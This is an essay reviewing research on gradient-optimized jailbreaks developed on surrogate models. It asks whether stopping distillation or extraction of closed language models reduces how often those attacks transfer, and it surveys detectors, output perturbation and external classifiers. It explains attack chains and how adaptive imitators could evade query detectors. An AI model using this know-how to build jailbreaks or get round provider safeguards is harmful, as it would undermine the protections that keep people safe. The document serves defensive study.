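# Can preventing model imitation blunt optimized jailbreaks against closed models?

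## Closed models, surrogates and attacks that transfer

Companies that sell access to large language models usually keep the models on their own servers. Customers can send text and receive replies, but they can't see the weights, the billions of numbers set during training that determine those replies. A model offered this way is called a closed model. Its developer has normally trained it to refuse certain requests, and a jailbreak is an input that gets around this training to obtain an answer the model should have refused.

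One automated way to find jailbreaks uses gradients, as training does, and so requires the model's weights. An attacker who lacks a closed model's weights can run the search on a surrogate, another model whose weights they do have, and then try the resulting jailbreaks on the closed model. Any downloadable model can serve as the surrogate, but an attacker may also train one on the closed model's answers, hoping the copy will share its weaknesses. Developers already try to prevent such copying, largely to protect their investment. It is less clear whether this also improves safety, because an attacker with a worse copy may still find jailbreaks that work just as well.

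### What an outsider can see

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one and repeats the process. A provider could share all these probabilities but doesn't need to. OpenAI's developer reference page, *Create a model response*, lists the content of an answer as either text or a refusal, with log-probabilities (the logarithms of the token probabilities) as an optional extra. Many current models also write a reasoning trace, which is intermediate text before the final answer. The option OpenAI lists for retrieving it returns an encrypted version, which customers can use to continue a conversation but cannot read.

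Some closed models do not even provide log-probabilities. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a 2026 thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user quotes the error message for the GPT-5 series, "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models." Outsiders querying such models get little more than the text of the answer.

The US standards institute, NIST (2025), calls an attack black-box when the attacker has little or no knowledge of the system beyond what queries reveal, and white-box when the attacker knows all of it. The difference matters because an attacker needs the model's weights to compute its gradients. A gradient is a list of slopes that show how fast some quantity rises or falls as each number in the input changes. Computing it for a neural network means working backwards from the output through every layer, using that layer's weights. The returned text doesn't provide these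 slopes either, because it changes in jumps. A small change to the input either leaves the answer exactly as it was or produces a different answer.

Probabilities are more useful because they change smoothly. NIST describes attacks on classifiers that estimate the gradient by submitting many inputs and comparing the scores, and says recent query-based attacks typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. The method suits images better than text because words can't be changed by small amounts the way pixels can. Each trial is also a query that the provider can log.

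### Searching with a gradient

With the weights in hand, the attacker starts from a loss, a single number that measures how far the model is from producing the output the attacker wants. If x is the input and y the unwanted answer, a natural choice is

L(x) = −log p(y | x),

which is near zero when the model is almost certain to give that answer and large when it is likely to refuse. The attacker then looks for changes to the tokens of x that bring L down.

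Trying every token at every position would take far too long, and here the gradient provides a shortcut. Inside the model each token is a vector of numbers, its embedding. Replacing a token whose embedding is e with one whose embedding is e′ changes the loss by approximately

(e′ − e) · ∇L,

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to e. One backward pass through the model yields ∇L, and simple multiplication then ranks all the possible replacements. The formula is accurate only for small changes, and swapping a word is not a small change, so the ranking is a guide to promising candidates and no more. An input found this way is a gradient-optimized attack. Wallace, Stern and Song (2020), in *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems*, used the technique to make translation systems fail, and the first universal jailbreak suffixes came from a related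 search. All of it runs on the attacker's own computer.

### The chain from answers to attack

An attack on a closed model through a copy has four steps. The translation study is a convenient example because it included all of them.

1. **Collecting.** The attacker submits inputs to the target and stores the answers. For English to German, Wallace and colleagues put about 4.5 million sentences to each of three commercial systems, from Google, Bing and Systran. They estimated that the data could cost as little as $10.
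2. **Training.** The attacker adjusts the surrogate until its answers match the stored ones. As Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, formalize it, the surrogate is the model M′ that minimizes the total discrepancy between M′(x) and the target's answer M(x) over all the inputs collected. The German copies came within 0.6 points of the originals on BLEU, a 100-point score of overlap with reference translations.
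3. **Optimizing.** The attacker runs the gradient search on the surrogate until an input makes it fail in the desired way.
4. **Sending.** The attacker submits that input to the target. In one case a change to a single token led Google's system to turn a temperature above 100 °F into 22 °C.

Imitation consists of both collecting and training. The literature also calls it model extraction, model stealing or unauthorized distillation. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2023) lists substitute, knockoff, copycat, student and clone among the names for the copy.

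NIST notes that extraction is often a step toward other attacks, and infers that preventing it can mitigate any later attack that depends on knowing the model's architecture and weights. This is the simplest safety case for anti-copying measures, but imitation does not reveal the target's weights. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) point out in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* that it could not do so even in principle. In many networks, one can multiply the weights going into a neuron by a positive number, divide the weights coming out by the same number, and leave every output unchanged, so no set of queries can tell the two versions apart. The attacker has complete knowledge only of the surrogate, so the attack is useful only if it also works on the target.

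### When is a copy close?

Whether an attack transfers should depend on how similar the surrogate and target are, and there are several ways to measure that similarity. Suppose the target answers eight of ten quiz questions correctly, and an attacker has trained two copies of it.

| | Target | Copy A | Copy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions 1–2 | right | right | wrong |
| Questions 3–8 | right | right | right |
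| Questions 9–10 | wrong | wrong, with the target's answers | right |
| Clone accuracy | – | 80% | 80% |
| Fidelity | – | 100% | 60% |

Clone accuracy is the share of the task a copy gets right, and the two copies are equally accurate. Fidelity is how often a copy gives the same output as the target, including its mistakes. Either copy would serve as a cheap replacement for the target, but copy A is more useful for finding inputs that make the target fail, because the target also fails on questions 9 and 10, whereas it correctly answers questions 1 and 2, which copy B gets wrong. Jagielski and colleagues, who drew the distinction between accuracy and fidelity, give this as a reason for attackers to care about fidelity, since more of the adversarial examples found on a high-fidelity copy will also work on the target.

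A high fidelity score can still be misleading. If the target answers a share a of the questions correctly and the copy a share b, both are right, and therefore agree, on at least a + b − 1 of them. Two models with 95% accuracy agree at least 90% of the time even if they have no mistakes in common. An attacker needs the two models to agree on odd inputs, far from the ordinary questions on which people usually measure fidelity. Jagielski and colleagues remark that such an attacker would care about agreement on perturbed data.

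Models that write whole paragraphs rarely agree exactly, so researchers score how similar their texts are instead. In *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained small Llama models on 1,000 answers from a much larger one, using six methods of imitation. Two of the methods gave almost the same average accuracy on six benchmarks, 61.05% and 61.10%, but their fidelity scores, which measure how close the copy's answers are in meaning to the target's, were 0.073 and 0.337. The method with the lower fidelity score used short answers extracted from the target's replies, while the other used the full replies. So copies can be about equally accurate but differ in fidelity in practice, as in the invented quiz, though part of this gap probably reflects the form of the answers rather than different mistakes.

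Clone accuracy and fidelity are measured from a model's outputs, while representation similarity is measured from its activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, measure it by feeding the same 10,000 harmless prompts to two models and recording each model's activations at a fixed relative depth. For each prompt, they find the 100 nearest neighbors in each model, meaning the prompts whose activations are closest to its own. The score is the number of neighbor pairs the two models share, divided by the number that occur in either. A score of 1 means that every prompt has the same neighbors in both models. In the quiz, a third copy might give all ten of the target's answers and still have low representation similarity, for example because it places a question about bread near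 questions about yeast while the target places it near questions about prices.

The measure requires the activations of both models, so outside researchers can compute it for pairs of open models but not for a surrogate and a closed target. They have to argue by analogy for closed models.

### Transfer with and without imitation

The transfer rate is the share of attacks that succeed on the target, counting only those that succeeded on the surrogate. When Wallace and colleagues tried to flip one chosen word in a translation, they succeeded on their copy of Google's system for 87.5% of inputs, and 22.0% of those attacks transferred. About 19% of all inputs therefore led to a successful attack on Google's system.

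Jailbreak studies also have to define success. Angell and colleagues sample ten answers to each attack and have another language model score each answer from 0 to 1 for how far it helps with the harmful request. They use the average score to measure the attack's strength on the surrogate and the highest score to measure its success on the target. Taking the best of ten answers gives higher figures than a single try would, so success rates from studies with different rules are hard to compare.

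Some attacks transfer even from a surrogate that never saw an answer from the target. Models resemble one another anyway, because their developers use similar designs and similar data. The transfer rate from such a surrogate is the baseline transfer, and the full rate splits into two parts:

transfer rate = baseline transfer + transfer added by imitation.

Preventing imitation can remove only the extra transfer gained by copying the closed model. If attacks built on a copy transfer 40% of the time and attacks built on an unrelated model transfer 35% of the time, even a perfect defense against copying would lower the transfer rate by five percentage points.

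Wallace and colleagues made two estimates of how often attacks transfer without imitation. In a laboratory test against their own translation model, attacks from an imitation transferred 38% of the time. Attacks between two models trained on separate halves of one dataset, with no imitation, transferred 11.5% of the time. Imitation thus accounted for 26.5 points, or about 70% of the total. Against Google's real system, they compared the imitation with a model trained on a standard set of human translations. Both models learned from the same English sentences, so the main difference was whether the German came from Google or from human translators. Attacks from the model trained on human translations transferred 8.8% of the time, about half as often as attacks from the imitation.

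On these figures, a complete ban on imitation would have prevented somewhere between half and 70% of the successful transfers. The paper describes the 11.5% as very rough, which is fair because each of those two models was trained on only half the data. The baseline also depends on the best surrogate an attacker can get without imitation, and it rises as public models come to resemble closed ones more closely.

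A lower success rate also does not stop an attacker who can try again. Suppose, unrealistically, that attempts succeed or fail independently. At a rate of 38%, five attempts give a 91% chance of at least one success, and at 11.5% they still give 46%. Real attempts from one surrogate tend to fail together, so repetition helps less than it would if they were independent, and each attempt is another query the provider could notice.

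### Where the defenses act

Some measures against model imitation limit the collection of answers, and others interfere with training on them. Rate limits, account bans and detectors that look for suspicious query patterns restrict how many answers an attacker can gather. With output perturbation, the provider changes its answers or withholds part of them so that an imitator learns less from each one. Perturbation in this sense includes encrypting the reasoning trace and refusing to return log-probabilities.

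A watermark is a statistical mark that the provider can later detect in a text or in a model trained on it. It provides evidence of copying afterwards but does not break any link in the attack. Oliynyk and colleagues class watermarking, together with monitoring, as a way of detecting theft rather than preventing it. It could reduce the number of jailbreaks only indirectly, for instance by deterring imitators who fear being caught.

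Defenses against imitation can't affect the optimization, which happens on the attacker's machine, and they don't block the finished attack when it reaches the target. Blocking it requires other safeguards, such as the target's refusal training and filters on its inputs and outputs, which apply wherever the attack came from. An attacker who starts from a downloaded model doesn't need to collect the target's outputs or train an imitation on them, and so never encounters the defenses against imitation.

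Those who do imitate may be adaptive attackers, who know the defense and adjust to it. NIST warns that motivated and well-resourced attackers can get around both query limits and the detection of suspicious queries. Liu and colleagues tested imitators that respond to marked answers by paraphrasing them, or translating them into French and back, before training on them.

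## Three views on whether preventing imitation protects a closed model

Researchers who study attacks developed on surrogate models disagree about how much a provider gains by making imitation harder. Some hold that attacks transfer because the surrogate resembles the target, so a provider who degrades the copy also makes the attack less effective. Others point out that public models already resemble closed ones, so attackers gain little from imitation. A third group accepts that copies help attackers but would put most of the effort into safeguards outside the model. Most of their papers, which cover image classifiers, translation systems and chat models, were written for another purpose, such as proposing a detector or a new training method.

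### Spoil the copy and the attack fails

Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018) give two reasons in *PRADA* for keeping a classifier confidential. The model is a business advantage, and a thief can use a stolen copy to find adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly so that a classifier mislabels them. Many of these will also fool the original. Juuti and colleagues concede that no defense stops every adversarial example and call confidentiality "one partial mitigation."

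1. An attacker without the target's weights has to run the gradient search on a surrogate.
2. An attack found on the surrogate works on the target to the extent that the two models fail on the same inputs.
3. Training on the target's answers brings the surrogate's failures into line with the target's.
4. The provider controls what those answers contain and how many of them each customer gets.

If all four hold, a provider can reduce successful attacks by making its answers less useful for training imitation models. The first is close to true by definition, but the other three could be false.

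Translation experiments offer good support for the third view. Wallace and colleagues wanted copies that were functionally similar to their targets, meaning that similar inputs lead to similar outputs, and they checked this by scoring each copy's translations against the target's. The closest copies scored about 70 BLEU, while two models trained on the same dataset from different random starting points scored only 62.1 against each other. In that experiment, imitation made two models more alike than sharing all their training data did. For chat models, Angell and colleagues found that training a surrogate on a target's answers increased both its representation similarity to the target and the success of jailbreaks developed on it.

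On the fourth premise, Juuti and colleagues report that class labels are enough to build an accurate copy, but that the probabilities behind the labels make attacks transfer better. If that is true more generally, a provider can withhold the probabilities to deprive this attacker of the most useful part of the answer without affecting customers who only want the label. Wallace and colleagues went further and changed the answer itself, searching for an alternative translation that pushes the copy's weights in the wrong direction when an imitator trains on it. This defense made attacks transfer less often, but it also made the provider's translations somewhat worse and slower to produce.

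The main difficulty in preventing imitation is that customers and imitators receive the same answers, and a good answer is useful to both. Juuti and colleagues acknowledge that an interface for querying a model necessarily leaks information about it. A provider can limit or obscure that information, but can't stop the leak completely without shutting down the service.

The second premise is also vague, because "to the extent" could describe many relationships between similarity and transfer rate. If the transfer rate rises steadily with similarity, any damage to the copy makes attacks less likely to transfer. But if most of the rise comes at low similarity, the provider could turn an excellent copy into a mediocre one and barely affect the attacks.

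### Public models already share the weaknesses

Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *PubDef*, consider an attacker who doesn't copy the target model. They discuss what they call systems-level defenses, such as keeping the weights secret, returning only the predicted class, and watching for odd patterns of queries. They judge these inadequate on their own, because an attacker can develop an attack on another model and use it against the target. The attacker needs only a downloadable model trained for the same task, a published attack algorithm and a few tries at the target. This takes few resources and little skill, and they expect it to become the most common threat to security-sensitive applications.

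Defenses against imitation don't affect an attacker who develops jailbreaks on public models. If those jailbreaks nearly always work on the closed model, the attacker would probably gain little by copying it.

That appears to be the case for ordinary image classifiers. Sitawarin and colleagues tested undefended classifiers that correctly labeled 96.3%, 81.5% and 80.4% of images in three standard collections. They gave the attacker a choice of 24 public models and 11 attack algorithms. Under the most effective pairing, accuracy fell to 0.0% on all three collections, so baseline transfer was as high as it could be.

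That zero can't be assumed to hold for jailbreaks. An image attack can change every pixel imperceptibly and succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label, whereas a jailbreak has to draw out a useful answer to a particular harmful request. Angell and colleagues describe transfer between language models as highly inconsistent, especially when the target has had heavy safety training.

There is, however, a general reason to expect models from different developers to share weaknesses. In 2024 Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola proposed the platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that models trained for different purposes and on different data, even different kinds such as text and images, are converging on a shared statistical model of the world. Their internal activations would increasingly place the same things close together. Angell and colleagues think that transferable jailbreaks exploit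 these shared representations. If so, a public model becomes a better surrogate for a closed one as both improve, and an attacker has less similarity to gain by imitation, even if no one defends against it.

The hypothesis says that models are converging, though, and the dispute is about how far they have converged so far. If the models in Angell and colleagues' experiments had already converged, imitation would not have made their jailbreaks transfer better. It is also unclear whether convergence extends to refusals. Two models might represent chemistry in much the same way because the facts of chemistry are the same for both, but still refuse different chemistry questions because their developers set different limits.

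Sitawarin and colleagues advise providers to use all existing systems-level defenses against imitation and heavy querying, and then to train the target to resist attacks from public models. They assume that the attacker cannot train a model or send the target many queries, partly because those defenses can prevent or limit such attacks. Their reason for concentrating on public models therefore depends partly on the defenses being in place, and a provider that dropped query limits and monitoring would again be exposed to the attackers they excluded.

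### Put the safeguards outside the model

Angell and colleagues' results support the case for preventing imitation, but they recommend something else. They think jailbreaks succeed because of how a model represents its inputs, and that gaps in its refusal training are only part of the problem. An imitator can bring a surrogate model's representations closer to the target's without asking the target any harmful questions. They conclude that any safeguard trained into the weights remains vulnerable to attacks developed on such a surrogate, and that strengthening the safeguard cannot fix this.

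They therefore want more work on external classifiers, separate models that check requests or answers and can block them. Their example is constitutional classifiers, a system that Anthropic researchers described in 2025. A provider can audit, adjust or replace a classifier without retraining the main model. With a classifier doing the checking, the main model also no longer has to weigh helpfulness against caution within a single reply. Recognizing a harmful answer may also be easier than building a model that never writes one.

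This imitator asks harmless questions that look like everyone else's, so a filter for dangerous requests won't catch them. To prevent imitation, the provider has to detect the imitator by the volume or pattern of its questions, or else give worse answers to ordinary questions, and its customers pay for good answers to those questions.

Angell and colleagues do not discuss measures against imitation, so the claim that such measures make attacks harder needs support from elsewhere. Juuti and colleagues provide some support by describing an attacker who wants to send as few queries as possible, to avoid detection, save money and get by with a small stock of realistic inputs. Anything that makes each answer less informative works against all three aims.

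An attacker has to build a surrogate only once and can then use it to produce any number of attacks. People can also share a jailbreak that works. An external classifier checks every attempt, including those by people who downloaded the jailbreak from a forum. This comparison slightly understates the value of anti-imitation measures, since providers replace their models often and a copy of last year's model may no longer be close to the current one. Still, it is probably the best reason to put more effort into external safeguards than into preventing imitation.

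Angell and colleagues recommend external classifiers but did not test any. They showed that one kind of safeguard has a weakness and inferred that another kind would do better. But a classifier is also a model, and outsiders can learn something about it from what it blocks, so an attacker might try to imitate it too. If that worked, limits on imitation would also help protect the classifier, and the two kinds of defense would complement each other more than compete.

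### What companies say they are protecting

AI companies spent much of 2026 fighting imitation, which they usually call distillation, but their stated reasons are not about stopping jailbreaks developed on copies of their models.

One view is commercial. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner told the US Senate in April that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all detected Chinese firms collecting their models' outputs. She said the firms meant to train competing models, which the US companies' terms of service forbid (Toner, 2026).

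The companies put more weight on security. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of running more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It argues that copies are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, so help with bioweapons or cyberattacks could spread without them. It adds that distillation undermines export controls because it lets foreign laboratories catch up by other means. The first concern in Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) is that companies have released near-frontier copies "without proportionally robust safeguards." An Anthropic help page makes the same point to customers.

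The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an industry body, also warns of capabilities being copied without their safety measures, including coding skills that could be used for cyberattacks. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described an effort to extract its models' hidden reasoning, which can help others reproduce what the models can do. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November, treats distillation as a matter of safety and national security and describes the aim as protection against "capability extraction." *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that the company supported this with an experiment on coding and defensive security work, in which student models trained on exact reasoning traces did better than those trained on summaries.

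Anthropic's February post and the Forum's brief describe harm from the copy itself. Neither claims that fighting distillation protects the original model from jailbreaks found on a copy. The companies fear a highly capable copy that refuses nothing. An attacker looking for jailbreaks needs a surrogate that still refuses, because otherwise the search has no refusal to overcome. Angell and colleagues preserved refusals in their surrogates partly for this reason. Such a surrogate can be far less capable than its target. A defense might therefore succeed by the companies' standard, by leaving rivals with a copy that codes poorly, and still do little about jailbreaks.

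Building a surrogate also seems to take less data than copying a model's capabilities. Anthropic estimates that its newer methods have cut the data that distillers harvest by around 90 to 99 percent. Applied to the 16 million exchanges it reported in February, that would leave between 160,000 and 1.6 million. Angell and colleagues used 52,000 of the target's answers for each surrogate. The smallest of the three campaigns, DeepSeek's, involved just over 150,000 exchanges, and the same cut would leave roughly 15,000 at most. The comparison is rough because Angell and colleagues imitated open models much smaller than Claude, and a surrogate for a frontier model may need more data. But a reduction that prevents someone from copying capabilities could still leave enough data to build a surrogate.

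The companies' campaign might help against jailbreaks indirectly. Anthropic warns that the danger multiplies when a laboratory openly releases a distilled model, because the copied capabilities then spread beyond anyone's control. Such a release would also give attackers a free surrogate already trained on the closed model's answers, so they wouldn't have to collect the answers and train one themselves. Stopping large-scale imitation would then make public models worse surrogates, which weakens the argument that free models make imitation irrelevant. How much worse depends on how much the distilled answers shape the released model, and they may be a small part of its training data.

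### Where the views part

Most of the disagreement comes down to four questions.

1. Does fidelity drive transfer? Those who want to spoil the copy need the answer to be yes over the range that a defense can reach, say from a good copy to a fair one. Among the pairs of open models that Angell and colleagues compared, very similar models always shared strong jailbreaks, but some dissimilar ones did too. Similarity may be enough for transfer without being necessary.

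2. Can defenses lower fidelity? Developers of defenses often measure something else. *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025), for example, presents a way to alter reasoning traces so that students trained on them solve fewer math problems, while the original model solves as many as before. The measure of success there is the student's lost accuracy. But a student that has become worse at math may or may not have become a worse place to look for jailbreaks.

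3. Do attackers need a copy? What matters here is baseline transfer against closed models with current safety training, for which older measurements are a poor guide.

4. Is the effort better spent elsewhere? Companies already have commercial and security reasons to fight imitation, and will presumably go on doing so whatever the effect on jailbreaks. What remains open is whether protection against jailbreaks justifies going further, at a cost to ordinary customers, when the same effort could go into external classifiers. Some customers already bear part of that cost. Anthropic's help page warns that software which rewrites earlier turns of a conversation may need adjustment to work with its latest measure against distillation.

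## Image classifiers: does a closer copy give attacks that transfer better?

Much of the case for preventing imitation goes back to experiments on small classifiers of digit or traffic-sign images. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) set out to show that someone who sees only the labels a classifier outputs can still make it fail. They had the company MetaMind train a classifier on 50,000 handwritten digits and host it online, then attacked it as outsiders.

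They had the target label a few images and trained a surrogate on the answers. To learn where the target switches from one digit to another, they altered the images over several rounds in ways that strongly affected the surrogate's output, and had the target label the results. One surrogate started from 100 digits drawn on a laptop trackpad and ended with 6,400 labeled images. It classified only 67.0% of test digits correctly, against 94.97% for the target, yet the target misclassified 78.72% of the images altered to fool the surrogate. Another surrogate, which started from 150 standard test digits, reached 81.2% accuracy, and the target misclassified 84.24% of the images altered to fool that surrogate.

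A companion paper, *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016), reports attacks on classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google that needed labels for only 800 inputs. Amazon's classifier misclassified 96.19% of the altered inputs, and Google's misclassified 88.94%. Both rates include baseline transfer. They also count any altered inputs that failed to fool the surrogate, so they are not quite transfer rates in the sense used so far.

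Papernot and colleagues concluded that there is "no strong correlation between substitute accuracy and transferability" ("substitute" is their word for a surrogate). They based this on traffic signs, where a surrogate with 60.12% accuracy gave attacks that transferred at least as well as those from surrogates with 71.42%. In their digit experiments, however, the correlation between accuracy and transfer was about 0.88 across nine surrogate designs tried against one target. The most accurate surrogate fooled the target with 75.74% of its images, and the three least accurate with between 43% and 54%. But the most accurate surrogate also had the same design as the target, and removing the layers that suit a network to images caused the largest fall in transfer, so the design may have mattered more than the accuracy.

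### Agreement and transfer come apart

Juuti and colleagues trained their surrogates more carefully and chose better queries than in earlier extraction attacks. With roughly 100,000 queries, this raised the transfer rate of targeted attacks, which have to produce one particular wrong label, from 10.6% to about 40% on digits and from 41.1% to 84.8% on traffic signs.

On digits, the surrogate's agreement with the target barely changed, rising from 95.1% to 97.9%. On traffic signs, the surrogate that agreed most with the target was the worst of three for finding attacks:

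| How the attacker made new queries | Agreement with the target | Targeted transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Papernot and colleagues' method | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| Steps toward randomly chosen classes | 47.6% | 84.8% |
| Random changes of color | 62.5% | 27.5% |

Agreement here is measured on ordinary test images and averaged over the types of sign. Changing the colors probably taught the surrogate to handle differences in lighting, which helps on ordinary photographs. The other two methods searched for the boundaries between classes, one of which an attack has to cross. So a surrogate can agree closely with the target on ordinary inputs and still reveal little about the target's weaknesses.

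An attacker who will accept any wrong label hardly needs a good copy. On traffic signs, such attacks transferred 91% of the time from a surrogate trained on 215 images, five for each of 43 types of sign, with only labels from the target. Someone could label that many signs by eye in an afternoon, so imitation probably contributed little.

Juuti and colleagues also compared attackers who see probabilities with attackers who see only labels. Seeing probabilities raised the surrogate's agreement with the target by at most three points. But with 50 images per class, it raised targeted transfer on traffic signs from 25% to 35%, and the transfer of attacks seeking any wrong label on digits from 48% to 65%. In 19 of 20 combinations, attacks transferred less often when the surrogate had a different number of layers from the target, even though a surrogate with more layers than the target generally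 agreed with it just as well.

### Exact copies and trained copies

If a copy gives the same output as the target on every input, any attack that works on one transfers to the other. Jagielski and colleagues call such a copy functionally equivalent and built the first practical method for producing one without access to gradients or the target's hardware. It works because the networks they studied compute functions made of linear pieces. Two pieces meet where a neuron switches on or off, and the change in slope there reveals that neuron's weights, up to a rescaling that no query can detect.

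The networks were very small by current standards. They had one hidden layer, with at least 100 fewer neurons than the image had input values, and they returned their raw scores to 64-bit precision. Jagielski and colleagues also proved that some networks would take an impractical number of queries to copy exactly. One specially constructed kind, 30 neurons wide with 8-bit pixel inputs, would take on the order of 10²⁴ queries.

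Attackers who train a copy on the target's answers, the usual method, can't expect it to match the target exactly, especially on the adversarial images they care about. In another experiment, Jagielski and colleagues trained several copies of a classifier of clothing images, changing only the random choices made during training. The copies agreed with the target on about 93% of test images, but on only 67% of adversarial images and 60% of random noise images. Fixing the random choices to match the target's raised agreement on adversarial images to no more than 74%. The 67% is not a transfer rate, because models that give different wrong labels count as disagreeing even though the attack fooled both.

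### What makes an attack transfer

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, offer an explanation that doesn't depend on overall agreement. They treat the loss as a measure of how far a classifier is from the correct label, so the attacker wants it to rise. Suppose the attacker can change an image by a total amount ε and follows the surrogate's gradient. If g is the gradient of the target's loss with respect to the image, and θ is the angle between g and the surrogate's gradient, the target's loss rises by approximately

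Δℓ ≈ ε · ‖g‖ · cos θ.

The length of g measures how sensitive the target is to small input changes and doesn't depend on the attacker's surrogate. The surrogate affects transfer only through cos θ, which Demontis and colleagues call gradient alignment. A provider who spoils imitations is trying to increase θ, while one who trains the target to be less sensitive is shortening g.

The cosine falls slowly at first. The attack keeps 87% of its effect at 30° and half at 60°, and loses all of it only at 90°. An attacker can also compensate by changing the image more, since doubling ε at 60° restores the full effect. This may be why a crude surrogate was enough on traffic signs when any wrong label would do. A defense would have to turn the gradient a long way to stop such an attack, so by this formula, making copies slightly worse would probably not help much.

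Demontis and colleagues tested this on classifiers that told handwritten eights from nines and on detectors of Android malware. Better-aligned surrogates gave attacks that transferred better. None of the surrogates had learned from the target's answers, so all the transfer was baseline transfer. For the digits, the target learned from 5,900 images and the surrogates from 5,900 others with their original labels. Cutting the surrogates' training data to a fifth made little difference for the best of them.

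Demontis and colleagues found that attacks usually transferred better from simpler surrogates, meaning ones that training had kept from fitting their data too closely. A complex surrogate has an uneven loss, so a gradient search can get stuck at a local optimum that exists only in that surrogate. A simpler one has a smoother loss that changes less when the training data change, so the target is more likely to share its weak points. Demontis and colleagues compared simpler and more complex versions of the same kind of model rather than removing layers. Their result therefore doesn't necessarily conflict with that of Juuti and colleagues, whose surrogates did worse when they had fewer layers than the target.

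The formula assumes that the loss changes almost linearly as the image changes, which is less plausible for large changes. An outsider also can't measure the alignment for a closed model, because that requires the target's gradient.

### Spotting an imitator's queries

After improving the attack, Juuti and colleagues built a detector for it, called PRADA. It looks at how a customer's queries relate to each other, not whether any single one is suspicious. For each new image, it finds the distance to the nearest earlier image that the target put in the same class. To save memory, it keeps only a subset of the earlier images for this comparison. For ordinary customers, these distances roughly follow a bell curve. An imitator who makes new images by altering old ones by a fixed amount produces the same few distances repeatedly, which show up as spikes in the distribution. Once it has 100 distances,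 PRADA starts running a standard statistical test of how well they fit a bell curve, and raises an alarm if the fit is too poor.

The detector caught Papernot and colleagues' method after 120 queries on digits and 430 on traffic signs. Juuti and colleagues' own best attack on traffic signs was harder to catch because its larger alterations happened to produce natural-looking distances between queries. A stricter threshold caught it after 440 queries but also raised many false alarms about customers who sent a series of photographs of the same sign, as a car approaching it would.

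If the provider cut off the imitator at that point, the surrogate would have learned from little more than its starting images. Juuti and colleagues estimate that 16.9% of targeted attacks from such a surrogate would transfer on traffic signs, compared with 84.8% from one that was not cut off. On digits, the figures are 6.5% and about 40%. This is good evidence that limiting imitation can reduce transfer, at least for attackers who need a particular wrong answer. The cutoff would do little against the attacks that already transferred 91% of the time after 215 images.

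An adaptive attacker can hide the spikes by adding queries that fill out the bell curve. Juuti and colleagues estimated that this would take at least three to ten extra queries for each useful one, depending on the attack, and found such queries hard to construct. An imitator who sends unaltered photographs may not need these extra queries. The simulated customers who sent random noise set off no alarms at suitable thresholds, so unrelated photographs would probably go undetected too.

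### Answers that mislead the training

In *Prediction Poisoning*, Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2019) objected that detectors assume too much about an imitator's queries. Their defense changes the probabilities in every answer, so it doesn't need to identify imitators. Like Wallace and colleagues' altered translations, the changed answers are meant to push the copy's weights in the wrong direction.

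Let d₁, d₂ and so on be the directions in which the weights must move to make the copy more confident in each class. Training on an answer with probabilities y₁, y₂, … pushes the weights along

u = y₁d₁ + y₂d₂ + …

The provider replaces y with other probabilities ỹ, which push along a = ỹ₁d₁ + ỹ₂d₂ + …, and chooses them to maximize

‖a/‖a‖ − u/‖u‖‖² = 2(1 − cos φ),

where φ is the angle between the two pushes. The new probabilities must still add up to one, and the total change from the honest answer must stay below a limit. Otherwise the provider could simply return nonsense.

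Suppose a copy has only two weights and three classes, and an answer of pure cat would push the weights in the direction (2, 0), pure dog (−1, 1) and pure car (−1, −1). The provider's unaltered answer for an image is 80% cat and 20% dog, which would push the weights in the direction 0.8 × (2, 0) + 0.2 × (−1, 1) = (1.4, 0.2). The provider checks which single class would push the copy furthest from that direction. Pure dog would push it 127° away and pure car 143° away, so the provider mixes some car into the answer.

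| Weight given to "car" in the mix | Returned cat, dog, car | Push on the weights | Angle from honest push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80%, 20%, 0% | (1.4, 0.2) | 0° |
| 0.25 | 60%, 15%, 25% | (0.8, −0.1) | 15° |
| 0.50 | 40%, 10%, 50% | (0.2, −0.4) | 72° |
| 0.75 | 20%, 5%, 75% | (−0.4, −0.7) | 128° |

Large angles harm the customer, who gets the wrong label from the third row on. In the second row the label is still right, but an imitator can discard the probabilities and train on "cat" alone. Training on the label pushes along (2, 0), only 8° from the honest direction, so it works better than training on the probabilities.

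In Orekondy and colleagues' experiments, when the defense had to keep the top label the same, imitators who used only that label recovered most or all of the accuracy they had lost. When the defense could change the label, those imitators' copies were nine percentage points less accurate. The provider can't see the imitator's weights, so it has to estimate the directions on a model of its own, and a randomly initialized, untrained model worked best.

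The strongest attack tested queries the target with unrelated photographs. Against it, the defense reduced the copy's accuracy on digits from 99.1% to 69.8%, while the target lost less than 1%. On photographs of birds, the copy fell from 65.1% to 41.9% and the target lost about 2%. For one image classifier, at settings that kept most of the target's accuracy, the defense turned the push on the copy's training by only about 25° on average, which slows the training but does not reverse it.

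Later defenses try to give misleading answers only to suspicious queries. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) describes one by Kariyappa and Qureshi that gives wrong predictions only for inputs unlike those the model was built for. *QUEEN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) tracks how much of each class a series of queries has covered and, past a threshold, returns answers meant to make the copy's training run backwards. Both defenses should leave most ordinary customers unaffected, but they again depend on distinguishing an imitator's queries from everyone else's.

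### Averaging the perturbation away

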